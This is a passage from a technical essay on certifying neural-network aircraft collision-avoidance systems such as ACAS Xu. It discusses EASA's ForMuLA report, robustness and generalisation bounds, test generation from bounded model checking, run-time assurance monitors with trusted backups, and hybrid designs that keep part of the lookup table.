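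His argument is stronger for a network trained to copy a table, because any disagreement with the table is unintended by definition and a solver can search for it. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, proving many properties can reduce the scope for unexpected behavior but cannot show that no important property was left out.

### Stability, generalisation and the ForMuLA report

*Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023, is the closest thing to a certifier's endorsement of formal methods for neural networks. According to EASA's announcement, the project addressed the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. It concluded that formal methods can help "assess machine-learning (ML) model stability, robustness, and compliance with intended behaviours".

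The partners demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. They used statistical methods to check data quality, and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity. A monotonicity requirement specifies the direction in which a change in an input may move the output. For example, a sign of greater wear must never raise the estimated life. ForMuLA does not recommend particular tools, and EASA adds that "scalability and applicability" need further development.

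In *The research objectives and expected outcome*, EASA describes ForMuLA as identifying formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". The bearing network informs maintenance on the ground, and its output doesn't affect the input it receives a second later, so verifying it involves no closed loop and no horizon. ForMuLA therefore supports the use of formal methods on single decisions, and extending its conclusion to a bounded check of an encounter is an inference. EASA has since moved somewhat closer to that case by choosing ACAS Xu for drones as one of three use cases in its Machine Learning Application Approval project, which studied the representativeness of data, generalisation and robustness.

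Cofer defines stability in terms of small disturbances around the training points. A single-decision check can show that the advisory stays the same under such disturbances, as Irfan and colleagues tried to do for small drones. A bounded check can also show what happens if the advisory changes. The engineer puts two copies of the closed loop in one formula, starts them at most $r$ apart and checks whether one can reach an NMAC while the other stays safe. For the ACAS Xu networks, checking ten steps this way requires 20 network copies and up to 6,000 binary variables.

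The distance between the two flight paths would be a poor test. In the invented vertical controller, an initial 10 ft difference shrinks by a tenth each second, to 4.3 ft after eight seconds, provided both runs have the same disturbances. But with real controllers, the paths can separate quickly and still be safe. If an intruder is almost exactly ahead, a tiny measurement error may send one copy left and the other right, with both avoiding the collision.

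Generalisation concerns inputs between the training points. One approach in Cofer's toolbox limits how fast the network's output can change. Suppose no score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance in the input, and that the winning score at a training point leads by a margin $m$. The lead can shrink by at most $2L$ per unit, because the winner may fall while its rival rises. The same advisory therefore wins everywhere within a distance of

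$$\frac{m}{2L}$$

With a margin of 4 points and $L = 1$, this distance is 2 units. Such regions around the training points always leave gaps at the boundaries between advisories, where the margin falls to zero, so they cannot cover the whole domain.

EASA's objective LM-04 goes further and calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants typically combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis, which can include robustness guarantees. A proof over a whole region is stronger than a sample of tests for the property it covers, because it applies to every input in the region. But it does not measure average performance, such as how often the network alerts unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

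If sampling $n$ independent test encounters produces no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, or 3 in 10 million for 10 million encounters. This holds only if the encounters represent the traffic that the system will meet. Two of the characteristics the FAA wants applicants to measure, the expected error and the level of confidence, are also statistical. A solver can help assess sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour over a defined range, so an applicant in either jurisdiction will need evidence from both sampling and a solver.

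### Test cases for the object code

A bounded check of a model can produce good tests for object code, though it cannot verify that code by itself. Every counterexample includes a complete set of inputs and a predicted outcome for each second. After repairing the controller, the engineer can keep the encounter as a test and run it on the target computer with every new version.

Bounded model checking can also generate tests. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain, Kroening and colleagues (2017) use it to derive tests automatically from formal low-level requirements, under DO-178 guidance. They aim to replace handwritten tests, and report that this took significantly less effort in case studies with industrial partners. Because the tests come from the requirements, they remain independent of the code, as DO-178 requires.

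Engineers usually generate such tests by asking the solver to prove something false. For example, to get a test in which the system changes a climb to a descent, an engineer asks the solver to prove that this never happens and uses the counterexample as the test. For a neural network, the engineer would have to work from higher-level requirements, because low-level requirements about multiplying and adding would test the arithmetic rather than the decisions.

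Even a successful check can supply a useful test. In the invented controller, the lowest possible separation at step 8 is 108.2 ft, which occurs when the encounter starts at 0 ft and the disturbance is −1 ft every second. The engineer can run that encounter on the target computer and compare the separation at every step with the model's. A mismatch would point to an error in the model, the code or the compiler, although agreement on one run would not prove that the model is right for other encounters.

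### A monitor and a trusted backup

The two hardest gaps in the table are behaviour that nobody thought to forbid and violations beyond the horizon. Designers can reduce both by limiting what the network can do in flight. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that applicants could not yet rely on either structural coverage or formal methods to rule out unintended functions in a learned component. The company instead proposed run-time assurance, in which monitors detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The network may still contain unintended functions, but the architecture should keep them from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers use formal methods to verify the architecture.

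The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for bounding the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft. The system used several different monitors, and some of its critical components were generated automatically from formal specifications. It remained safe even when the network had defects.

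Taxiing is an easier case because an aircraft on the ground can stop. An airborne aircraft can't, so its backup must itself be able to avoid a collision. The network is still useful alongside a trusted backup because the backup can be much cruder. It might climb or turn earlier and more sharply than necessary, which would be acceptable only if it happened rarely.

Cofer and colleagues tested the idea in flight (*Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*, 2022). According to Cofer's later outline of the demonstration, the test aircraft received the intruder's position by radio broadcast. After an alert, a neural network and a backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. A monitor from Collins predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assessed the results and selected the plan to fly.

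The scenarios included several encounter geometries, a moving area of bad weather and a network with deliberate defects. In another scenario, the system replanned to extend the period that the monitor assessed. Cofer gives no separation distances and no count of encounters or switches. The demonstration is evidence that such a monitor can work with a neural planner aboard an aircraft, but a short series of flights can't establish how reliable the combination is. Even 30 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

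### Why the look-ahead needs a safe ending

A monitor that predicts the next few seconds performs a small bounded check in flight. It starts from one estimated state instead of a large set, so it can run quickly, but its result also holds only up to a time horizon. A plan that is safe up to that horizon may still leave the aircraft where nothing can prevent a collision.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, the intruder stays level, and the network keeps advising "clear of conflict". The backup is an immediate climb at 1,500 ft/min, which takes 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. A monitor that looks five seconds ahead detects the NMAC only when the aircraft are at most five seconds from losing horizontal separation, so it switches to the backup too late for the climb to gain 100 ft in time.

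| Backup's response | Time to gain 100 ft | Shortest sufficient look-ahead, in whole seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.6 s | 7 s |
| Standard pilot with a 5-second reaction | 10.6 s | 12 s |

The last column includes one extra second because the monitor runs only once a second and may narrowly miss the conflict on one check. These numbers apply only to this geometry. If the intruder can accelerate upwards at an eighth of g, the climb never gains more than 39 ft, so no look-ahead is long enough for that backup.

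Making the look-ahead longer is therefore not a general solution. The designer instead needs a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. If $U$ is the unsafe set and $F_a(s)$ contains every state that may follow $s$ one second later under action $a$, the monitor and the backup must satisfy

$$F_a(s)\subseteq R,\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing,\qquad F_{b(r)}(r)\subseteq R\ \text{ for every } r\in R$$

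where $b(r)$ is the backup's action in state $r$. The monitor checks the first condition every second before it accepts the network's action. Engineers prove the other two in advance, along with the safety of the motion between decisions. If the aircraft start in $R$, they stay there. An acceptable action leads back into $R$, and if the network proposes any other, the backup's own action leads back into $R$.

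With this condition, a look-ahead of one second is enough, whereas five seconds without it were not. Run-time assurance still requires a proof beyond the horizon, because the set $R$ must be an invariant for the aircraft under the backup, but that proof is about a simpler controller instead of the network. If an encounter has a justified time limit, an offline bounded check can supply the proof by showing that the backup avoids every NMAC until the encounter ends. The formula contains no neural network, so checking a long horizon takes far less computation.

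The check of the backup controller must start from the states in which the monitor could hand over control. The network may have left the ownship in a steep descent or a strong turn, and the switch may take a second. The recoverable set also depends on assumptions about the sensors and the intruder. If these are too optimistic, the monitor may switch too late, but if they are too cautious, it will override correct advisories and could cause a conflict.

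Run-time assurance could make an aircraft safer without reducing the certification work on the network, since EASA won't lower the network's assurance level just because of the system around it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA likewise gave the Collins cruising-altitude network no relief on the ground that it was only a software sub-component.

### Part of the table as a safety net

For ACAS Xu, the table that the networks imitate is an obvious backup, and the aircraft may not need all of it. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design that uses machine learning for most of the function and keeps part of the table as a safety net.

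By a rough calculation, this could fit. The thinned table has 120 million points, each with five 4-byte scores, or 20 bytes in total. Existing hardware has a limit of about 120 MB, which leaves room for the networks and nearly 6 million points, about 5% of the table. If the networks disagreed with the table at 2.02% of its points, the rate for Julian and colleagues' large network, storing those points would take about 48 MB. The real requirement would be higher, because the system also needs an index to find the stored points and must cover regions where agreement could not be proved.

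Such a design does not need to predict the encounter. Before flight, engineers divide the input space into regions and verify in which of them the network gives the table's advisory. In flight, the system identifies the current region and uses the network if that region was verified, or the stored table if it was not. If the hybrid gives the table's advisory in every state, the aircraft will fly exactly as they would with the full table, given the same starting state, intruder and pilot responses. This holds however long the encounter lasts, so the comparison needs no horizon. Existing evidence about the table, including its simulated risk ratio, then applies to the hybrid too.

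That conclusion depends on an exact definition of agreement between grid points. A weaker rule might accept any advisory that the table gives at one of the surrounding points. Each decision would look reasonable, but a sequence of them could differ from anything the table would produce, so the closed loop would need a separate check. With several intruders, matching the best advisory for each one may also be insufficient, because ACAS X combines the scores before choosing a manoeuvre. Two networks could agree with the table on each intruder separately and still lead to a different combined choice.
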